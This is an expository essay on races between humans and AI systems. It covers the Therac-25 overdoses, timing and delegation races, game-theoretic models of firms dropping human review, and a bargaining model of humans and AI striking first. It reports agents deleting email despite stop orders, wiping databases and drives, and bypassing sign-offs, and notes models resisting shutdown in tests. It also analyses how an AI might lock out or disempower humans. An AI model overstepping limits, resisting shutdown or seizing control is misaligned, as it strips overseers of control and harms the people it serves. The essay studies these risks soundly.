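# Races between humans and AI systems in decision-making: how they arise, how to assess their risk, and what limits to set

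## What a race between humans and AI systems is

A race between humans and AI systems occurs when people and software act on the same matter at different speeds and the outcome depends on the order or pace of their actions. Such races can arise wherever software acts without waiting for a person, as in automated trading, computer security or military defence. They now also arise in ordinary office work, because companies and private users give tasks to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a user's goal by taking actions themselves, such as editing files or buying goods. The phrase "human-AI race condition" has no standard definition, but it comes from computing, where a race condition is a well-understood fault.

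### Race conditions in computing

A race condition is a fault in which a system's result depends on the uncontrolled order or timing of events. For example, suppose a warehouse's stock record shows ten units, and two sales programs run at the same time. Each program reads the number, subtracts what it has sold and writes the new number back. If the program that sold three units finishes before the program that sold two begins, the record correctly goes from ten to seven to five. But if both read the ten before either writes, one writes seven, the other overwrites it with eight, and the record includes three units that have already been sold.

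Neither program contains a wrong instruction, and each would pass a test on its own. The fault occurs when one program reads the record and the other changes it before the first writes its result. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which gives one program sole use of the record and makes the other wait. Without a lock, the fault may appear only once in thousands of runs, and it can disappear when an engineer investigates because the extra monitoring changes the timing.

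AI agents that share files can have the same problem. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating such agents, defines a "structural race condition" in which two agents read the same version of shared data and both save their changes, the second without rereading the data after the first save. In a human-AI race, a person takes the place of one of the agents.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Hospitals had eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits and regulators' files.

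The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumours, it aimed an electron beam at the patient and spread the beam with magnets. For deeper tumours, it drove about 100 times as much current into a target to produce X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, so the main danger was that the machine would use the higher current with the wrong equipment in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that protection.

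On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The screen showed her correction and the words "beam ready". But the software was already setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It checked for edits only while a marker in its memory was on, and it cleared that marker after the first of several passes, so her correction did not change the beam settings. A separate task running at the same time read the corrected entry and positioned the turntable to match it. The software appears not to have checked whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

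The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The console reported an underdose and "Malfunction 54", a code that the centre's manuals did not explain. The operator, used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up from the table. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same sequence at the same centre gave a second man a fatal overdose. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the operator that the speed of typing triggered the fault. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast the edit had to be.

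The Tyler operator was quicker than the software allowed for, and her patients were hurt because her decision and the machine's action came in an order nobody had planned.

A different race caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A software counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero. An operator pressed "set" at that moment, and a patient who was supposed to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors caused the other three accidents. They also found that the Tyler fault existed in the Therac-20, but there it only blew fuses, because the independent circuits kept the beam off.

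Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents mainly on bugs. They note that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as a situation the designers left out, rather than from coding errors. The warning also applies to AI systems, because software can work exactly as designed and still leave a person no time to object.

### Three forms of race

In a timing race, a human's decision, veto or halt must take effect before an AI system's action does harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, describes one example. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting her email in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop but could not halt it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

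A race to delegate is competition in which those who hand decisions to AI gain an advantage over those who leave them to people. Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle. One owner reviews every price change in the evening, while the other lets a program match rivals' prices within minutes. The first owner's prices are always hours behind, so he loses sales even though he has made no mistake. Eventually he either buys the program too or closes. This can happen even if neither owner thinks the program has better judgement, because the program is faster and customers compare prices.

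A first-move race is a conflict in which humans and an AI system each do better by acting against the other first. Two business partners who share a bank account can face the same problem after falling out. Each would rather leave the money alone, but fears that the other will empty the account in the morning, and so goes to the bank tonight. An owner and an AI system could be in the same position if the system runs the firm's accounts and has a goal that a shutdown would defeat. The owner gains by revoking the system's access before it can lock her out, and the system gains by locking her out first. Both sides therefore have a reason to strike, unlike in a timing race, where one side is only trying to stop the other.

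One form of race can lead to another. When the owner buys the pricing program, he also gives up the evening he used to have for catching bad prices, so delegating the decision leaves less time to veto it. Among 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues found 60 in which a failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it. Agents working with high autonomy were involved in 54 of those 60, but in only 242 of the 695 overall. The researchers draw no inference from this difference, because public reports do not show how often each kind of failure happens in use. Still, one would expect such a difference when an agent finishes more of the work between human checks.

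Delegation can also make the person slower. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people who hand more work to a capable system get less practice in the judgement that overseeing it requires, and become less able to catch its errors. Slowness also encourages delegation. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an article in the security trade press, imagines an adversary whose AI turns a software flaw into a weapon within minutes while the defender's repair waits for a human reviewer. Every race lost this way becomes an argument for removing the reviewer. Fear of being attacked first adds to the pressure to delegate, because it makes automatic retaliation attractive. *AI Race*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Book, points out that systems built for such retaliation could turn an accident into a full war.

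### Harm window and intervention time

A person loses a timing race with an AI system when the intervention time, *T*, is longer than the harm window, *W*. The intervention time is how long the person needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide, and make the decision take effect. The harm window is the time between the first sign of a dangerous action and the point at which its harm can no longer be prevented.

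Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice an alert, 60 to understand it, 15 to decide and 5 to cut off access, so that *T* is 100 seconds. She easily wins the race if the window is ten minutes. But in one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds, which is less time than she needs to notice the alert.

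The four steps can overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, makes this point about much the same sequence and adds that an automatic limit can act on a warning before anyone understands it. It is easy to underestimate how long the last step takes. In an example about software that monitors chat messages for threats, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes testing and approval procedures that delay a change after staff have decided on it, while threats continue to slip through.

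The window opens with a warning sign, which is useful only if it reaches someone in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats oversight as monitoring plus intervention, identifies the delay between a warning cue and the possible failure as a limit on what an overseer can do. Sometimes there is no delay. When Apple's AI summaries announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place, the first sign of the error was the false summary already on people's phones. At Tyler, nobody could have stopped the first pulse, which lasted under a second, but the second came only when the operator pressed a key. Seeing the patient might have stopped her, but that day the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

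How long the window stays open depends on what people can undo. A file in a recycle bin can still be recovered, so a bin or a backup can extend the window from seconds to weeks. Wang and colleagues report that Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, wiped a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the bin. Designers therefore largely set *W* by choosing which actions an agent may take and what those actions leave intact.

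Many losses are also partial. The Meta director was too late to save 200 messages but saved the rest of her inbox. Since both durations vary between occasions, the quantity to estimate is the probability that *T* exceeds *W*.

### In, on and out of the loop

Whether a person has to hurry depends on how the system is set up. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, as with the lock in the warehouse example, so the person cannot be too late to stop it. Waiting causes delays, which a competitor may not accept. A person who approves hundreds of requests a day is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

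When a human is on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. Timing races happen in this arrangement. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the system runs. People can change its settings beforehand or decide not to run it again, but during a run only a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts the system when a set condition is met, can stop it.

The term "human in the loop" is used in different ways. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses it for someone able to intervene in every decision cycle, which does not require the system to wait. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) focus on what the person's answer can change, using a route planner as an example. If the planner offers a driver one route to accept or refuse, the driver can only halt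 the process, which they call trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver decides the outcome but has no part in drawing up the list. If the driver and planner work back and forth from the choice of destination onwards, the driver shapes the whole plan. A required signature may give a person very little influence by this measure.

Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient reaction time and delayed notification among the ways oversight fails, and class both as faults of process, separate from human failings such as fatigue. That seems right, because a supervisor who has only nine seconds to save a database is not careless for failing to do so.

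An approval step can also fail without a race. Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### The race to build AI

"AI race" more often means the contest between companies or states to develop the most capable systems. In a model of that contest by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, firms cannot use the same resources for both speed and safety. The contest may not be a race in the usual sense. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for the one who does it.

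In a development race, people compete with one another for the technology. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) likewise lists unsafe development races separately from the economic displacement of humans and from "human enfeeblement", the loss of ability through reliance on machines. A development race can add pressure to human-AI races, because a company in a hurry may release agents that have been tested less and that stop less often to ask. But human-AI races would continue even if every laboratory stopped work tomorrow, since the kettle seller would still face a rival with a pricing program.

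### Acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable risk

An acceptable risk is one so small that people ask for no further precautions. A tolerable risk is one they accept for the sake of a benefit, provided it is kept as low as is reasonably practicable. An unacceptable risk is one that people think no ordinary benefit justifies. These labels apply to a use and its benefit as much as to a machine. In February 1987, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine therapy. The agency allowed exceptions when an individual patient's need for treatment outweighed the risk, provided staff used extreme caution and strictly followed the safety procedures. Canada's regulator went further and required AECL either to tell hospitals how to run the machine safely or to tell them that they could not.

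## Why competition can take decisions away from people

Regulators could weigh the benefits of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, against its dangers on behalf of every patient. But a firm deciding whether people should keep reviewing its AI system's decisions mainly considers its own gains and losses, which depend on what its rivals do. Firms can therefore race to hand decisions to AI even if they would all prefer to keep their human reviewers.

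### A two-firm example

Suppose two payment companies use AI agents to approve transfers over a shared network. Each has staff who review the agents' decisions, and each earns 10, in millions of dollars a year. A company that drops review approves transfers faster and takes 3 from a rival that keeps it. But unreviewed agents sometimes make mistakes that freeze the network, so each company that drops review costs both companies 2 in expected accidents. One company's earnings then depend on both choices:

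| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | 10 | 5 |
| Company drops review | 11 | 6 |

If the rival keeps review, a company that drops it gains 3 in business, loses 2 to its own accidents and ends with 11. If the rival has dropped review, a company that keeps it loses 3 in business and 2 to the rival's accidents, and ends with 5. If it drops review too, it keeps its customers but loses 2 to each company's accidents, and ends with 6. Each company does better by dropping review whatever the rival does, so both drop it and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

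Each company judges the risk correctly but drops review because half the damage from its accidents falls on the other. Suppose a law makes each company pay its rival for that damage. A company that drops review while its rival keeps it now earns 9 instead of 11, which is less than the 10 it gets by keeping review. If the rival has dropped review, a company earns 7 by keeping it, including 2 in compensation, and still earns 6 by dropping it, because the 2 it pays and the 2 it receives cancel out. Each company therefore earns more by keeping review, whatever its rival does.

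The result depends on the numbers. Let *g* be the business that a company takes from its rival by dropping review, and *a* the accident cost to each company. Dropping review changes the company's own earnings by *g* − *a* and the two companies' joint earnings by −2*a*, so there is a dilemma whenever *g* > *a* > 0. Compensation raises the company's cost of dropping review to 2*a*. That is enough to deter it when *g* is 3 and *a* is 2, but if *g* were 5, both companies would drop review and pay the compensation.

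Compensation also fails when victims cannot claim it. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, compare AI with steam power. Steam industrialists argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete, while deadly boiler explosions stayed frequent into the early 1900s. The paper draws a similar lesson from social media, where those who moved first benefited, while people with little say were harmed.

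### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

The two companies make one choice each. Most people decide how much to check an AI system's work again and again, and their habits change with experience. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this process, starting with five strategies that a user can follow:

- **Reflective augmentation:** the user argues with the output and accepts a conclusion only after working out the reasons herself.
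- **Collaborative synthesis:** the user and the system revise drafts in turn.
- **Supervisory verification:** the user audits the output before using it.
- **Selective offloading:** the user checks work when the stakes are high and lets the rest through.
- **Instrumental delegation:** the user accepts the output unless an error is obvious.

After each use, the user gets three signals: how competent the system seems, what errors she has noticed, and how much effort checking takes. These signals, her past experience and her priorities determine which strategy she uses next. A user who mainly wants to understand her subject delegates more as her trust grows, then pulls back when she finds errors. A distrustful user starts by auditing everything and ends up auditing selectively. But a user who mainly wants to produce a lot checks little, so she finds few errors and her trust stays high, a pattern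 Hila calls "throughput lock-in".

Hila argues that when many users interact, each does best by delegating while others check, next best when everyone checks, worse when everyone delegates, and worst by checking alone. The payment companies' earnings of 11, 10, 6 and 5 follow the same order. But Hila expects members of a small group with a shared goal, such as a start-up, to do best by following the same standard as their colleagues, so they can agree on a high standard by talking about it.

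The model has three possible outcomes for a whole population. In "delegation lock-in", careful users give up checking because the majority produces more than they do. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority of careful users prevents this. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions impose rules on disclosure and checking that change what pays. Hila describes the pull towards lock-in with an equation for the benefit *U* that each user gets when *n* people delegate:

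*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the benefit each user gains from every additional person who works the same way. Past some level of adoption, *P* falls as the number of delegating users, *n*, rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Suppose that *C* is 2, *r* is 0.03, and *P* falls from 8 to 6 as *n* grows from zero to 100. The benefit to each user still rises from 4 to 6, so delegating becomes more attractive even though everyone's work gets worse.

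Hila assumes this order of payoffs and does not measure it. The model shows how sensible individual choices could lead to lock-in, but not how likely that is. Hila also expects that lock-in could break down if undetected errors pile up and nobody can tell good products from bad ones.

### When delegation helps people cooperate

Delegation can also make a group better off. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy whoever does better. In the paper's game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a common fund. Each can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the group falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses whatever they have left.

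The model compares players who act for themselves with players who leave the game to a program. The only difference is that people playing directly can make a mistake in any round, while those who delegate can make one only beforehand, by picking the wrong ready-made program or setting up their own badly. The program then carries out its strategy exactly. Populations using ready-made programs reach the target more often than those playing directly as long as the chance of a mistake is below about 45%. For people who set up their own programs, the limit is about 16%. This is mainly because mistakes allow players who never contribute to become more common, and even rare mistakes during play have a large effect.

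Terrucha and colleagues also let players choose whether to delegate. Delegation becomes the more common choice if the chance of a mistake is below about 38% with ready-made programs, or about 9% with programs the players make themselves. People copy success, as in a race to delegate, but here the group gains from it.

Experiments partly support this. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) found that people who delegated behaved more cooperatively. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results from a larger test, in which 460 people played in groups of four that each needed to collect 80 units. People who programmed an agent contributed in more of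 the rounds, but their groups split the contributions less equally. When players could choose between five sizes of contribution, 91% of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, significantly more than the groups that delegated. With three sizes, there was no significant difference in success, although the delegating groups collected more than they needed in the first game, averaging 92 units.

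Delegation can also encourage dishonesty, as it did in experiments reviewed in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026). *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites evidence that people request more dishonesty when they can give a machine a general goal than when they have to specify each action. In the paper's own model, people choose which kind of AI agent will act for them. Nobody's moral preferences change, but moral AI changes how much different kinds of people earn, and therefore which kinds become more common.

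Whether delegation helps seems to depend on what the person was contributing. In the common-fund game, people who play for themselves make mistakes that a fixed program avoids, whereas at the payment companies, people catch the program's mistakes. The model by Terrucha and colleagues leaves out that benefit of human involvement because its programs never malfunction and nobody can usefully interrupt them.

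### Selection by markets and states

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the evolutionary argument to whole economies. Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Hendrycks argues that it will shape AI too, because companies use different AI systems, copy the ones that succeed and abandon the others.

He expects people to hand decisions over to AI systems gradually. At first, staff check the system's output carefully. After months or years with nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with broad goals, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, and may give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to do this fall behind those that do.

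*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that as AI systems make more of the decisions, business can become too fast for people to follow, which gives companies a reason to delegate even more. At the payment companies, this would increase *g*, because customers who are used to instant transfers are less willing to wait for a reviewer. The paper makes a similar argument about states. Military leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they thought that holding back meant a 99% chance of losing a war. Even if they all preferred less automation, they might not trust their adversaries to hold back.

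Hendrycks also argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn more. This may not hold generally, because customers will stop using agents that steal from them or ignore their instructions. The argument is strongest where the harm is hidden or falls on someone else. But the race to delegate does not depend on systems being selfish, since perfectly obedient ones could also displace human reviewers.

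*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any accident or rebellion. People influence the economy and the state through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and also because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose out to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. These losses of influence can reinforce each other, because people with less economic power also have less political power.

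Compensation for accidents would not solve this problem, because people could end up with little say over how their society runs even if every delegated decision were better than the one a person would have made.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. They depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas he expects protest, political conflict and countries that adopt AI at different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

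This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would be strong enough to prevent it. The two payment companies would drop review even if everyone who worked there opposed doing so. To be effective, opposition has to change what is profitable, for example through laws, strikes or boycotts.

### The race between developers

Some of the pressure to delegate comes from the companies that build AI, since those in a hurry may release less-tested agents. According to UChicago Harris, in the Chicago model of competing developers, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter the race. Firms may keep racing even when they expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not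 they took part, so they may as well try to win.

In the same model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving cautiously leads its rivals to slow down too. This could not happen in a simple prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice is the same whatever the other does.

People often call the race between developers, or between the United States and China, a prisoner's dilemma, and conclude that neither side can risk stopping. Whether this is right depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad the developers think it would be. Suppose one developer thinks a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as winning would be good. If its rival pauses, building is a bad bet whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, because at 5% the 95% chance of winning balances the 5% chance of a loss 19 times as large. If the rival builds, pausing gives little protection, since the rival's system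 could cause the same catastrophe. The developer then does better to build and hope to win.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds, so both pausing and both building are stable outcomes. An agreement to pause needs less enforcement than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side wants to break it while the other complies, but each has to be confident that the other is complying. If the chance of catastrophe were only 1%, however, the same developer would build even if its rival paused.

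The payment companies could be in a stag hunt too. Suppose a company that drops review alone gains only 1 of the 3 that its rival loses, because the other customers go back to cash. It then earns 9, less than the 10 it earns if both keep review. If its rival drops review, though, the company still does better by dropping it too, earning 6 rather than 5. With these numbers, a company should keep its reviewers if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. An outside auditor who confirmed that both companies still had reviewers could be enough to prevent the race, without any fines or compensation.

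### Whether human review adds safety

All of these examples assume that dropping review causes accidents. There is a serious possibility that it does not, especially where automation bias leads reviewers to approve nearly everything. In that case, *a* is zero and both payment companies still earn 10 after dropping review, plus whatever they save on wages. If reviewers make things worse by overruling good decisions, competition pushes both companies towards a better outcome.

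*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when it is rational to hand over a decision to an AI system. It considers how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its goals match the person's, and which options and problems it can reach that the person cannot. Suppose a manager must bet on one of two equally likely outcomes, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she chooses alone, she expects to break even. If she knows that an AI system always leans towards the outcome that turns out to be true, she expects to gain 1 by letting it choose.

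A manager may find a system worth using even if its goals differ somewhat from hers, just as people use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay. But Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every kind of decision requires her to expect that, once she learned the system's beliefs and preferences, she would agree with those preferences. They conclude that this requires near-perfect alignment, which supports delegating particular tasks rather than everything.

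Competition rewards a company for delegating decisions wherever an AI system is faster or cheaper, even though the system may not be more accurate there. A clean record is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. If reviewers have checked 300 decisions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that approves 100,000 transfers a day would make about 1,000 errors daily. Rare errors that freeze the whole network would be even harder to rule out.

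### How fast organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to doubt that the race will be quick. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving rapidly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on these capabilities. They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones.

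If they are right, a payment company cannot dismiss its reviewers as soon as a better model comes out. It first has to rewrite contracts, satisfy auditors and insurers, and decide who will answer for mistakes. Its rival has the same problems, so neither gains much of a lead for some time. Companies would also tend to delegate first where results are easy to check and losing the human reviewer matters least.

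That delay would give governments and companies time to act, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want them to use it to reform institutions. The delay would not necessarily change the outcome, because slowing a prisoner's dilemma does not change its payoffs. New companies could shorten the delay. A start-up that never had reviewers has no department to reorganise, and its older rivals may have to respond before they are ready.

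### What evidence would separate these views

The most useful evidence would come from firms that use the same AI system for similar work but face different amounts of competition. If competition leads firms to remove people from decisions, firms with close rivals should stop having people review the AI's decisions earlier than firms with little competition, even where reviewers still catch serious errors, and firms that keep human review should lose customers. If human review adds no safety, firms with little competition should drop it too, and accidents should not increase. The accident count would have to include accidents that hurt rivals and the public, because a firm's own losses are only part of the damage.

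Outside audits could help to distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, firms would probably keep their reviewers once audits confirmed that their rivals had kept theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information would probably make no difference, and only a penalty or a change in what customers want would get firms to keep their reviewers. Experiments can test whether fear of falling behind makes individuals give up checks, but not how a market responds over several years.

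The argument about organisations concerns when firms will drop review. If it is right, we should expect them to do so when contracts, insurance and working practices change, often long after a suitable model becomes available. If competitive pressure is stronger than Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect, we should expect rivals to follow within months of the first firm to drop review, and start-ups to force older companies to drop it sooner.

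Firms rarely announce that they have stopped checking something, so this evidence will be hard to collect. It would be easier to collect if a law required human review in some regions before others. Researchers could then compare accidents and market shares in regions with and without the requirement, and see whether firms dismissed their reviewers again if the law lapsed.

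## Why humans and AI systems might each gain by acting first

A first-move race, unlike a race to delegate, can arise only if an AI system's goals conflict with people's. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law would push humans and advanced AI systems into such a race, and that giving the systems some legal rights could get both sides out of it.

### A game of attack

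The argument covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful. People can switch off a weak system, and they pose no threat to an overwhelmingly strong one. A moderately powerful system has some chance of escaping human control but takes a serious risk if it tries. The argument applies even if the system is not conscious and does not hate anyone.

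Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company often has good reason to, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. But a system cannot achieve its goal after it is shut down or retrained, so it has a reason to resist. In tests, some existing models have resisted being shut down or given new goals. If a powerful system resisted, the authorities would probably help the owner, so the system would have to treat them as opponents too. Most of the danger falls on people other than the company that benefits from the shutdown.

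Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a game with two moves. A side that attacks tries to disempower the other permanently. For humans, that includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. A side that ignores the other pursues its own goals and leaves the other alone. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI system 0 |
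| Humans ignore the AI system | Humans 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These numbers depend on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains the resources that the other side would have used, so attacking alone yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Fighting destroys some of what there is to win, so an attack by one side reduces the total from 6,000 to 5,000. Attackers have the advantage over defenders, so a side facing an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacks by both sides destroy more than an attack by one, leaving 2,000 in total. The result is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two payment companies, so both sides attack.

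In the game, the two sides choose at the same time. Timing matters because a side that holds back while the other attacks gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein add that neither side would want to wait too long, although a short delay could be worthwhile if it let a side plan its attack better.

The result depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact values. If attacking alone yielded only 2,500, the game would be a stag hunt, and peace could hold. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the relationship in roughly this way, with mutual cooperation bringing more than dominance. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely used to model conflict without law and because it is the hardest to escape. That is a good reason to prepare for it, but it does not show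 that humans and AI systems would face it.

### Why the two sides might not make a deal

Most conflicts do not end in war, because war is destructive. Goldstein starts from this fact in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and applies the bargaining model that Fearon (1995) set out for conflicts between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two sides are dividing a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* and the winner takes the rest. A side that wins with probability *p* therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and its opponent expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If the odds are even and war destroys 20% of the pot, each side expects 0.4. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

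Since such a division always exists when fighting harms both sides, the model must include a reason why wars still happen. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that there is a deal both sides would prefer to fighting even when striking first brings a large advantage. However, neither side can commit to keeping the deal.

For example, suppose two sides are contesting something worth 1. Whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins. Striking first is then worth 0.6, and being struck first is worth 0.2. An equal split gives each side 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 each would expect from a war in which chance decided who struck first. But either side can gain another 0.1 by breaking the agreement and striking. No other split prevents this, because each side would need at least 0.6 and there is only 1 to share.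 If striking first gave only a 0.55 chance of winning, it would be worth 0.45, and the equal split would hold. A first-move race therefore requires that striking first raise a side's chance of winning above 0.5 by more than its loss from fighting.

### Disagreement about who would win

Two sides can also fail to make a deal because they disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose humans think they would win with probability 0.8, while the AI system thinks it would win with probability 0.6. If each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, whoever won, humans will not accept less than 0.7 of that value, and the system will not accept less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, so no division satisfies both. If both sides had put the humans' chance at 0.6, humans would have needed 0.5 and the system 0.3, leaving 0.2 to bargain over.

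Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely between humans and AI systems. A model's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to whether it would win a conflict. Humans and AI systems have never fought a conflict, and it might be over computer networks rather than land. AI systems may act in unexpected ways in new settings, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. Even if both sides had the same facts, they might analyse them differently. Some people may regard AI systems as tools that could never fight back, and so assume humans are certain to win. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff.

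This explanation has limits. Powell notes that fighters usually learn each other's strength after a few years, yet many civil wars last much longer. Learning more can even make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure what would satisfy Hitler and made concessions to find out. It went to war after becoming more confident that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him.

### When one side is growing stronger

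In the bargaining model, war can also occur when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose the two sides divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods, and value later gains as much as present ones. Humans would win a conflict with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.4 in the second, because the AI system is growing stronger. A conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and whoever wins in the first period keeps both pots.

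If humans fight now, they expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If they wait, they can get at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the AI system could fight and expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will not accept less than that. Humans can therefore get at most 0.5 in the second period, or 1.5 in total. They do better by fighting now, even if the system offers them the whole pot in the first period.

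Both sides would still prefer a deal that gave humans 1.75 over the two periods and the system 0.25. War now would give the system only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1. But even if humans got the whole first pot, they would need 0.75 of the second to reach 1.75. The system would then have to accept 0.25 when it could get 0.5 by fighting, so it would have good reason to promise this split in the first period and break the promise in the second.

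If humans would still win with probability 0.7 in the second period, the system could expect only 0.2 from fighting then. Humans could get up to 0.8 in that period and 1.8 in total, so peace could hold. With these numbers, no offer the system can make is enough to keep the peace if the humans' chance of winning in the second period falls below 0.6.

The AI system may also gain by striking early if it sees that humans are about to attack. Suppose surprise would raise its chance of winning in the first period from 0.1 to 0.3. Its expected gain from a war would then rise from 0.1 to 0.5. If it did not expect an attack, it would do better to wait and let its strength grow.

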